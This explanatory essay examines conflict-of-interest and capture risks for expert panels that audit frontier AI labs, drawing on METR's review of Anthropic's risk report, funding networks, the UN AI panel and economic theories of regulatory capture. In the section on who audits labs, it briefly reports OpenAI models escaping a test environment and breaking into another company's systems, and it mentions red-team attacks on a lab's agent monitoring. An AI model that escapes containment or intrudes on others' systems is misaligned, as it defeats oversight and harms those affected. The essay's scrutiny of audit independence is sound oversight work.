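# Conflict-of-Interest Rules for Small Panels That Audit AI Labs

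## What is an AI audit panel, and what counts as a conflict of interest or capture?

An AI audit panel is a small standing group of outside experts who examine AI labs' safety claims and reach findings together. An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models; statutes call it a frontier developer. Its safety claims are statements such as "this model cannot yet replace our junior researchers" or "our monitoring would catch a model that tried to evade its limits". The public can rarely check these claims because the evidence is in internal test results, training records and the knowledge of staff. A reviewer, someone who examines a lab's claims and does not work for that lab, can check them if the lab grants access. But few people understand these systems well enough to do the job, and many of them have worked for a lab, own part of one or hope to join one.

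In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "audit" for rigorous third-party checking of a lab's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They wrote that such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted an early review by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as reaching the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In everyday use, the word covers almost any outside examination with some privileged access.

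The practice grew quickly in 2026. In March a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts this as the first assessment from inside an AI lab. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in all the leading labs. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named four organisations for a similar programme on 16 November and presents the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. From 2028 an Illinois law will require large labs to hire an independent auditor every year.

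### Who audits AI labs

In 2026, specialist evaluator organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do most AI audits. They employ their own researchers and negotiate access with each lab. The small standing panel is modelled on expert committees in other fields, such as the outside physicians and statisticians who advise drug regulators. Conflict-of-interest rules that suit a committee of individuals may work poorly for an organisation, so the existing arrangements need to be considered separately.

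An evaluator organisation can place its staff in a lab as embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work there for a period with access to non-public systems, data and staff. The amount of access varies. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved, and that they had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

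In another arrangement, the lab writes a risk report on itself arguing that some danger is low, and an outside reviewer judges whether the evidence supports that argument. The reviewer often sees unpublished material but does not need access to the lab's live systems.

An auditor hired under statute has a narrower task. Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the duties listed in the statute. The lab must have an audit, but it still hires the auditor, much as a listed company hires the accountants who check its books.

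For a publicly appointed expert panel, a government or other public body chooses named individuals, who usually keep their ordinary jobs. Their conflicts of interest come from their own shares, former employers, friends and career plans. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator organisation depends on the labs' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so its most pressing conflict is probably institutional.

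A panel would also normally cover several labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the closest example so far, a pilot run in those two months on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR is a single organisation and used its own staff.

### One audit from appointment to publication

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes an unusually full account of how the work proceeded, which makes it a good audit to follow. It shows where a tie could sway reviewers, though nothing in it suggests that one did.

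The first step is appointment, and labs have mostly chosen their own reviewers. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who comes on site and may screen them for conflicts of interest, so OpenAI helps decide who is impartial enough to review it. A reviewer who wants the lab to invite them back also has a conflict. Brundage and colleagues warn that this pressure remains even where the fee does not depend on the result.

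The next step is scoping, or choosing what to examine. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Labs also shape scope in advance. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. A reviewer who helped build a lab's monitoring system could steer an audit away from it, or include it and end up assessing their own work. A narrow scope can also let a lab technically keep a promise while a serious risk goes unexamined.

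Anthropic first gave a small METR team access to evidence on 6 March, in a non-public document containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could also question Anthropic employees in a shared Slack channel. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. A reviewer with friends in the lab will probably learn more from them, but will also find it harder to publish something that embarrasses them.

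The reviewers then had to judge Anthropic's case, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic staff followed up with those five, and the company then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR objected that "below 50%" could mean anything from no risk to a coin toss, and that follow-up conversations might push employees towards reassuring answers.

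METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, with "critical" meaning likely to affect the report's key conclusion. It found several significant problems and no critical ones. It concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low, but it agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. That evidence included METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that without this other evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some of the problems as critical. Reasonable reviewers could draw the lines between these grades in different places. Grading is therefore where a tie to the lab could do the most harm with the least trace, since a reviewer could write "significant" instead of "critical" without stating anything false.

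Drafting took another month. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One version assessed the risk report as it stood. The other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, and so dropped one significant issue and one minor one. The significant issue was a factual error. The report said that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Brundage and colleagues think labs should have this chance to correct errors if someone records their comments. Without a record, outsiders cannot tell whether a change corrected a fact or softened a judgment. METR dealt with this by publishing both versions in May, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

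Redaction is the removal of sensitive passages before release. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they were material, and how they balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests with the public's. In the later review, Anthropic had the right to redact METR's own text but did not. A conflict of interest can lead a reviewer to accept a doubtful redaction because contesting it would harm their relationship with the company.

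The last step is publication. Anthropic held a general veto over the release of METR's review, a power that METR wants limited to redactions in future. Anthropic did not use the veto, but a reviewer who knows that the lab can block a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one. In older arrangements, the lab often reported the findings itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI labs on safety, that it described outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

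### Conflicts of interest on a seven-member panel

Suppose a public authority appoints a seven-member panel to audit four labs, A, B, C and D. At least five members must take part for a finding to count. One member worked for Lab A until a year ago. Another owns shares in Lab B. A third works at a research institute that receives funding from an investor in Lab C. The other four have no known ties to any of the labs.

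A panel member has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as shares, a job prospect or a friendship, creates a risk of bias in their judgment, whether or not bias occurs. Their primary interest is getting the finding right. Saying that someone has a conflict therefore doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing.

A conflict is actual when the interest bears on the matter in front of the reviewer. The shareholder has an actual conflict once the panel opens its audit of Lab B, even if they judge the lab fairly. Before that audit is on the agenda, the conflict is potential, meaning that a foreseeable event would make it actual. A conflict can also push a reviewer to be too harsh. If Lab A and Lab B compete for the same customers, a damaging finding about Lab A might raise the value of the shareholder's stake in Lab B. A rule that covers only interests in the lab under audit would miss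 this conflict.

A perceived conflict exists when a reasonable outsider would suspect bias even though the reviewer has nothing to gain or lose. The institute employee may have a perceived conflict if the investor's grant pays for unrelated work and does not affect the employee's salary or prospects. If the institute would cut the employee's post without the grant, the conflict is actual. Perceived conflicts matter because the public cannot repeat an audit based on secret evidence and has to decide whether to trust the auditors.

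The authority has several ways to respond:

- **Disclosure** means making the tie known. The institute employee declares the investor's grant and still takes part in the audit of Lab C.
- **Divestment** means getting rid of the interest. The shareholder sells the shares in Lab B. This can be slow, because many AI labs are private companies and, as Brundage and colleagues note, former employees may struggle to sell at short notice.
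- **Recusal** means taking no part in a particular matter because of a conflict, while remaining on the panel. The former employee sits out the audit of Lab A and works on the other three.
- **Disqualification** means exclusion from the panel altogether. The authority turns down an applicant who still works for Lab D.

Rules can also set time limits. A recusal window is a fixed period after a reviewer's tie to a lab ends, during which the reviewer takes no part in matters about that lab. A two-year window would keep the former employee out of matters about Lab A for one more year. A post-service restriction bars a reviewer from working for the audited lab for a fixed period after the audit. Both are called "cooling-off periods". A fixed term is a set length of service on a panel, after which the member must leave or be reappointed. Rotation is the required replacement, after a set time, of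 the person or firm that audits a given organisation. An access log is a record of who saw which system, document or person, when, and why.

### Capture, bribery and honest error

Regulatory capture occurs when an oversight body persistently favours the interests of those it oversees over the public's. Individual members have conflicts of interest, whereas capture describes how the whole body behaves over time. Either can occur without the other. A panel might include a member who owns shares in a lab and still reach sound findings, and a panel with no declarable ties might gradually adopt the labs' view because everything it knows about AI safety comes from their staff.

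In bribery, a reviewer knowingly accepts money or a favour in return for a particular decision. Capture happens when reviewers absorb the outlook of the people they are supposed to check, which can occur without any bargain or dishonesty, and they may sincerely believe what they write. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, come to feel part of the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

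Honest errors don't consistently favour one side. The inaccurate survey statement in Anthropic's risk report favoured the company's conclusion, but a single mistake is weak evidence of bias, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. Suspicion should grow only if mistakes favour the labs in audit after audit. With a small panel, such a pattern would take years to detect. If the seven members audit each of the four labs once a year, they produce only four findings a year. Even if every finding contained an error, and honest errors were equally likely to help or harm the lab, all four would help the lab in one year out of sixteen by chance. Conflict rules are therefore based on ties, which a panel can identify in advance, rather than on proof of bias.

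## Why do people qualified to audit AI labs often have ties to them?

Most of these ties come from ordinary careers in a very small field. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its US counterpart had far fewer resources.

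METR's website now lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team, and they have a lot to cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices by October. A month later, METR took one of the four places in OpenAI's programme for embedded assessors, according to Mowshowitz.

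No one seems to have published a count of how many reviewers once worked for a lab, own shares in one or are applying to join one. But even moderately common ties would shrink the pool of reviewers for a panel that covers several labs. Suppose 30 qualified people have the specialty a panel needs, and each of four labs has ties to a fifth of them. If the ties to one lab were independent of the ties to the others, only 41%, or about twelve people, would have no tie to any of the four. Real ties probably cluster, since someone who has worked for one lab is more likely to have worked for another. That would leave somewhat more than twelve, though some of them would be busy or uninterested.

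### Inside knowledge and pay

Until recently, a lab was almost the only place to learn how a lab works. Charnock and colleagues point out that most outside evaluations of frontier AI have not included access to labs' live internal systems. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators had rarely, if ever, received training data, access to the inner workings of models, or even basic documents on how a lab trained and deployed a model. Evaluators usually had a few weeks for testing, and sometimes only days.

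An audit covers many kinds of work. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that it cannot audit a role it lacks. If he is right, a panel needs someone who understands large training runs, someone who understands how AI agents are monitored, and so on for every other role at the lab. The obvious candidates are people who have held those jobs.

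The argument is stronger for some parts of an audit than for others. A biologist can judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen without having worked for an AI company. Conventional security auditing is an established trade with its own firms. Brundage and colleagues think that many graduate students, postdocs and professors have much of the technical skill audits require. It is harder to find an outsider who can notice that something is missing from a lab's monitoring records, because few outsiders have seen a complete set.

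Pay draws people towards the labs too. Labs are widely believed to pay far more than evaluators do, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of salaries for similar work, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Labs can also give their staff shares, which METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, cannot. If a lab's value rises, the gap between the two jobs grows even if both salaries stay the same. Public bodies face a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues favour an oversight body outside the civil service partly because it could pay more than government does, which they consider critical when competing for staff with a lucrative industry.

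### Shares in the labs

Brundage and colleagues say that many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies, though they give no figure. They worry that excluding all of these people would leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, they propose that the lead auditor should own no direct stake in the lab under audit and should disclose any indirect one, while everyone else on the team may own shares but must disclose them.

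A direct stake means owning the lab's shares. An indirect stake might be a holding in an index fund that includes the lab, or shares in a company that owns part of it. Suppose a former engineer still has $2 million of shares in Lab A, and a colleague has $300,000 in a pension fund that keeps 1% of its money in the same lab. If a harsh finding cut the lab's value by a tenth, the engineer would lose $200,000 and the colleague $300. A rule that disqualified both would exclude almost anyone with a pension once the labs' shares were in the big stock indices.

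Because shares in a private lab are hard to sell, they can also outlast a former employee's other ties to it.

### Donors who fund evaluators and invest in labs

Evaluators that refuse money from labs have few other sources of funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Labs ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared across labs, and labs funded some of them. The rest of the money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was more concentrated than chance would explain. The study counted only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some links.

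METR's arrangements are stricter than the general pattern. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator. The list of supporters gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether losing any one donor would hurt METR. METR does, however, use a significant amount of free model access from the labs.

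Critics have mostly focused on one large funder, Coefficient Giving, which The Next Web notes was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to the commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it recommends where roughly a third of AI safety funding goes. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. These ties are a weaker argument against METR, whose incomplete list of supporters doesn't name Coefficient Giving.

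The concern may grow if an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it, a possibility raised in *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement. (Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and its donors backed AI safety research early.) METR addresses this directly by banning donations from lab employees, but it also accepts money from pooled funds, whose managers combine many people's donations and choose the recipients. The summary of the ban on METR's website doesn't explain what happens if a lab employee gives to such a fund and its managers then choose METR.

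### Bak-Coleman's map of the AI Evaluator Forum

People in this field know each other well. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AI auditing has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might all be hired as auditors. Co-writing a paper is hardly a conflict of interest, but most members of a panel drawn from such a list would already know each other.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published a map of these connections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* on 28 November 2026. He was responding to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. One of the letter's conditions for embedded evaluators was that labs should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman asked whether the forum's own members met that condition.

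Bak-Coleman mapped links of money and staff between AI companies, charities connected to effective altruism, and the forum's members, with sources that readers can trace. A simpler version added the billionaires who supply the money. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all of them. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now runs the evaluator Guidelight. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the forum member CDT. He calls the map "by no means exhaustive" and says he used AI extensively to help build it.

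Bak-Coleman's argument is about appearances as much as influence. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, staff imagine that METR has published a potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole network. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators' money came from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He expects some readers to reply that particular donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles or particular ex-employees have sold their shares. He answers that the problem is the structure, not anyone's intentions.

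The map makes it hard to describe the forum's members as outsiders to the industry. But it doesn't measure the strength of each tie, which is most of what matters for conflict rules. A grant might be half of an evaluator's budget or a fiftieth of it, and a former job might have ended last month or ten years ago. The map also has no comparison group. A similar map of nuclear engineers or tax lawyers would probably show many ties too, and without one it is unclear whether AI evaluation has unusually close ties to its industry or is just a small field.

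A map of reviewers' ties to labs can't show how the reviewers behaved. That would require giving the same evidence to reviewers with many ties and reviewers with few, then comparing their findings. No one has yet done this for AI audits. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a single case, and people could take it as a sign of either independence or bias, since METR faulted the evidence but accepted the conclusion.

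Social ties are a good reason to demand safeguards, because people who have worked together for years are more likely than strangers to share assumptions, and because ties are one of the few things outsiders can check. It therefore seems too strong to say, as some defenders of evaluators would, that critics should ignore social connections and judge only what organisations do. But ties are a poor reason to conclude that any particular finding was too soft.

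### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

The United Nations ran into the same problem even with a much larger pool to choose from. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from over 2,600 applicants. Like an audit panel, it is a standing group of experts whose value depends on people believing that it is independent, but it assesses existing research and has no power to inspect labs.

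The UN's brief published rule, in its *FAQ* on the panel, requires members to declare any interest, whether financial, professional or personal, that might give rise to a conflict. According to the UN record of his remarks, Secretary-General António Guterres told members that they serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution, and that this independence is "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards". *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that the panel's founding document did not say how its rules of procedure would be set. The UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity each left their rules to a meeting of all member states, and those rules cover conflicts of interest.

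According to the UN, Ukraine's representative objected to an appointment to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, saying that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but included no amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture.

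On 25 September, the news outlet Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That is a serious admission for a body with "independent" in its name, but it is not an admission that the conflicts changed what the panel wrote. Without itemised declarations, the public can't tell whether any member's salary or research depends on those donors.

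The UN had trouble even with 65 applicants for every seat. It looked for "outstanding expertise", and outstanding experts tend to hold several roles. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, the commentator Kahl (2026) gives the example of the British commitments of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. Bengio chaired a report commissioned by the UK government. The government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has been shown to check the roles in combination.

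The panel's critics also have ties. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both disclosed these ties at the end of the article.

### Could a panel do without insiders?

The best argument for using insiders as auditors is that they know where to look, which seems right. An auditor who has run a lab's safety tests knows which results people tend to leave out and can ask for them. This is a reason to give an audit access to insiders' knowledge, but it doesn't show that insiders should decide the outcome. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent lab employees could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. They concede that the subcontractor could end up doing all the real work, with the lead auditor in charge in name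 only, and suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would help.

Former lab employees also tend to lose useful knowledge as their ties to the lab weaken. An engineer who left a lab last month knows its current systems but probably still has shares and friends there. After five years, most of those ties may have weakened, but much of the knowledge will be out of date.

A second defence is that a donor's investment influences a reviewer less directly than a salary would. This is mostly fair. A lab employee has a manager who can punish an unwelcome finding. When an investor gives to a charity that funds an evaluator, several people stand between the investor and the reviewer, who may not know what the investor owns. The investor's wishes are also harder to guess, since someone who owns part of a lab might still fund an evaluator because they fear what the labs are building.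 But this distance protects the reviewer only if the evaluator could survive losing the money. Brundage and colleagues note that in financial auditing, a client usually counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Evaluators could likewise publish the share of their annual income that comes from each of their largest donors.

A panel without ties to labs might still be competent. It would not be if it needed specialists in every part of a lab's work and could recruit them only from the few hundred people who now work in evaluation. Universities are the main alternative source. Brundage and colleagues doubt that there will be enough disinterested auditors in time without active efforts to recruit and train academics. Academics can have conflicts of interest too, since a doctoral student who audits a lab this year may want a job there next year. Their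 ties to labs are more often future than past, and questions about past employment would not reveal those future ties.

### Which ties would fade as the profession grows

The labs' near-exclusive hold on inside knowledge should weaken first. Every embedded assessment teaches some outsiders how a lab works, and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should give those people steady work. But the newest techniques will still start inside the labs, so audit teams will probably always need some people who recently left a lab.

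Narrowing the pay gap would take well-funded audits or slower growth at the labs. A larger supply of auditors won't close it alone, and could hold down their fees. Shareholdings should become easier to deal with if more labs list on a stock exchange, because former staff could then sell when a panel asked them to. But the staff who leave each year bring new shares with them, and listing would also give anyone with an index fund a small indirect stake.

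As the field grows, evaluators could depend less on a few donors if governments, insurers or an industry levy paid for audits. Brundage and colleagues list all three as options. If the labs paid instead, evaluators would have a direct financial tie to them rather than an indirect one through donors.

Friendships between auditors and lab staff would be less common if the profession had thousands of members spread over many countries, but at present all eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Embedding auditors in labs, however, creates new friendships there.

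## How can a tie lead a reviewer to a lenient finding?

A reviewer might go easy on a lab because they expect something in return, or because their tie to the lab has changed what seems reasonable to them. Economists have mostly studied the first cause, and psychologists the second. Conflict rules need to address both, since a penalty can deter a reviewer who knows a finding is too lenient but will probably do little to deter one who believes it is fair.

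### Stigler on who acquires regulation

The economic theory goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. In his account, industries get regulation from politicians in exchange for the votes and resources that political parties need. Governments can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can use those powers to gain subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on rival products or fixed prices. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each person loses so little that hardly anyone bothers to find out. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which he said cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year.

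An AI audit has a similar imbalance. A lab can lose a lot from a harsh finding, while the benefit of an accurate one spreads across millions of people who will never read it.

Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every US state had such limits by the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler then compared the limits on four-wheel trucks in 48 states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where the roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. A second test, on when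 states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results that Stigler called "not robust".

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although few serious discussions of capture now leave the article out. Fifty years later, ProMarket published a reassessment arguing that Stigler "overclaims", with his line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example. That criticism seems fair, because evidence about truck weights and barbers' licences is weak support for a rule about regulation in general.

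Stigler's advice holds up better. Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads it regulated. Stigler compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought preaching to the commissioners was useless and recommended, among other changes, rewarding them on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers. But his theory is about industries and political parties, and it doesn't explain how an individual official comes to write a lenient finding.

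### A supervisor who can hide evidence

The economist Jean Tirole's 1986 paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes a model with three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. In an AI audit, these would be the public authority, the lab and the reviewer.

The agent knows something that the principal does not, such as how cheaply it can do the work. The supervisor investigates and sometimes finds proof, which they can show to the principal or hide, but cannot forge. If the proof would cost the agent money, the agent will offer the supervisor up to that amount to hide it. A principal who foresees this can pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting the proof, or can reduce what the agent stands to lose.

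Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied this reasoning to regulated firms in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). They concluded that the way to guard against capture is to reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation. In their model, the threat of capture also leads to weaker incentive schemes, because a firm that keeps less of the profit from its efficiency has less reason to hide how efficient it is.

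The more a critical finding would cost a lab, the more the lab can offer a reviewer to avoid it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a critical finding would delay a product and cost the lab $5 million. The lab can't safely hand over cash, so it offers something indirect, such as a consultancy, that is worth only 40 cents to the reviewer for each dollar the lab spends. It could still offer a benefit worth $2 million, which no public panel could match with a bonus for critical findings. If the authority instead demanded a repair costing $500,000, the lab's best offer would be worth only $200,000. Lowering the stakes has a drawback, though, because an audit won't make a lab safer if failing it costs the lab nothing.

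Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the principal uninformed. This follows from the assumption that a supervisor can hide proof but not invent it. A lab that wants to look safer than it is needs only the reviewer's silence, while a rival that wants the lab to look dangerous needs evidence, which may not exist. A working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* contrasts this result with a pure market theory, in which the group willing to pay the most gets its way.

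In an AI audit, though, much of what a reviewer knows is judgment that nobody can prove or disprove. When METR decided that its objections to Anthropic's survey were "significant" and not "critical", no document could settle the matter. Economists call this soft information. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that a supervisor with only soft information is still worth having, provided that the supervisor and the agent keep some secrets from each other when they collude. That is mildly reassuring, but it may be less so when the reviewer used to work at the lab and can guess most of its secrets.

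### When leniency pays

A reward can be a future job instead of an immediate payment. Brezis and Weiss (1997) noted that where open bribes are too risky, a firm can offer a regulator a later job that pays more than the regulator could earn elsewhere. They called this an implicit bribe. Only the extra pay counts, because the regulator could have earned the rest anyway. The regulator's current salary doesn't count either, since it is the same whatever they decide.

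For a reviewer who cares only about money, leniency pays when

(*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>S</sub>) × *B* > *q* × *F*

Here *p*<sub>L</sub> is the chance of a reward after a lenient finding, *p*<sub>S</sub> is the chance of the same reward after a strict one, and *B* is what the reward is worth. The chance that someone detects the leniency is *q*, and the penalty if they do is *F*.

Suppose a lenient finding raises a reviewer's chance of a job at the lab by 20 percentage points, and the job is worth $1,000,000 more than their next best option. The expected gain is $200,000. If there is a 5% chance of detection, and detection would cost the reviewer $2,000,000 in fines and lost earnings, the expected penalty is $100,000. The reviewer therefore has an expected net gain of $100,000 from being lenient.

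A post-service restriction delays the job. If the reviewer discounts future money at 15% a year, a two-year wait cuts the gain to about $151,000 and a five-year wait cuts it to about $99,000. All these figures are invented and serve only to compare the remedies.

| Rule | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction, 5% detection | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
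| Two-year wait, 5% detection | $151,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Five-year wait, 5% detection | $99,000 | $100,000 | Barely not |
| No restriction, 10% detection | $200,000 | $200,000 | Break-even |
| Two-year wait, 8% detection | $151,000 | $160,000 | No |

In this example, doubling the chance of detection has about the same effect as making the reviewer wait five years. The wait needed also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year instead of 15%, it would have to last about 14 years to make leniency unprofitable. A two-year restriction might have little effect on a patient reviewer with a comfortable income.

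The chance of detection is hard to raise, however. To penalise a reviewer for writing "significant" instead of "critical", someone would have to show that the reviewer knew the problem was critical. For soft judgments like this, the chance of detection may be below even 5%.

The temptation to be lenient comes from the difference between *p*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub>, not from how often reviewers join labs. A lab that hires 60% of its lenient reviewers and 40% of its strict ones creates the 20-point gap in the example. If it hired 60% of both, no reviewer would have a reason to be lenient, even though more reviewers would end up working there. A count of former reviewers on a lab's payroll therefore can't show bias unless someone also knows what those reviewers found.

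A lab can encourage leniency without promising anything. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that hiring is public, so each hire can show the next regulator that the firm rewards leniency. They found that restrictions based on what the regulator reported are usually more efficient than a blanket ban. An authority could, for example, let a reviewer join a lab soon after criticising it but impose a long wait after a favourable finding. This would weaken the incentive to be lenient, but it would also penalise reviewers who honestly clear a safe lab, and might tempt some to find fault where there was none. The rule would suit audits based on hard evidence better than those that depend on judgment.

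The condition also leaves out much of what a real reviewer would consider:

- **Conscience.** Many people would refuse even if the sums favoured leniency.
- **Fear of losing.** The arithmetic counts a 5% chance of losing $2,000,000 as a cost of $100,000. Someone who would lose their house might fear it far more than that.
- **Reputation and future access.** A reviewer known to be soft may lose other work, while one known to be harsh may not get back into the lab.
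- **The other members of a panel.** One lenient member out of seven changes the finding only if some of the others go along. The lab also has to learn who argued for leniency before it can reward them.
- **Who agrees to serve.** A five-year restriction might keep good people off the panel altogether, and the table gives it no cost for that.

The biggest omission is that the reviewer in the example knows that the finding is too lenient.

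### Could ambition make a reviewer stricter?

A reviewer who wants a job at a lab might be tougher on it. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argued that a regulator may become more aggressive to show a firm their qualifications. Finding a flaw that a lab's own staff missed shows more skill than approving a report. A regulator who hopes to move into industry also has a reason to learn more about it, which can make them better at regulating. In the terms used above, *p*<sub>S</sub> could be higher than *p*<sub>L</sub>, and leniency would then cost the reviewer money even with no chance of detection.

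Che went further and argued that even the possibility of collusion can help. A regulator who hopes to strike a private deal must first find something the firm wants hidden, so they look harder. Sometimes the deal falls through, and the principal benefits from the extra work.

This second argument exposes a weakness in the first, because a reviewer can show skill in what they discover and still be lenient in what they publish. An ambitious reviewer could impress a lab's engineers by finding a serious gap in its monitoring, then please its managers by agreeing that the gap is minor. Ambition would then make the investigation more thorough but the report softer. Che's prediction seems most likely to hold where the reviewer must publish whatever they find, or hopes to be hired by a different employer that values a reputation for rigour.

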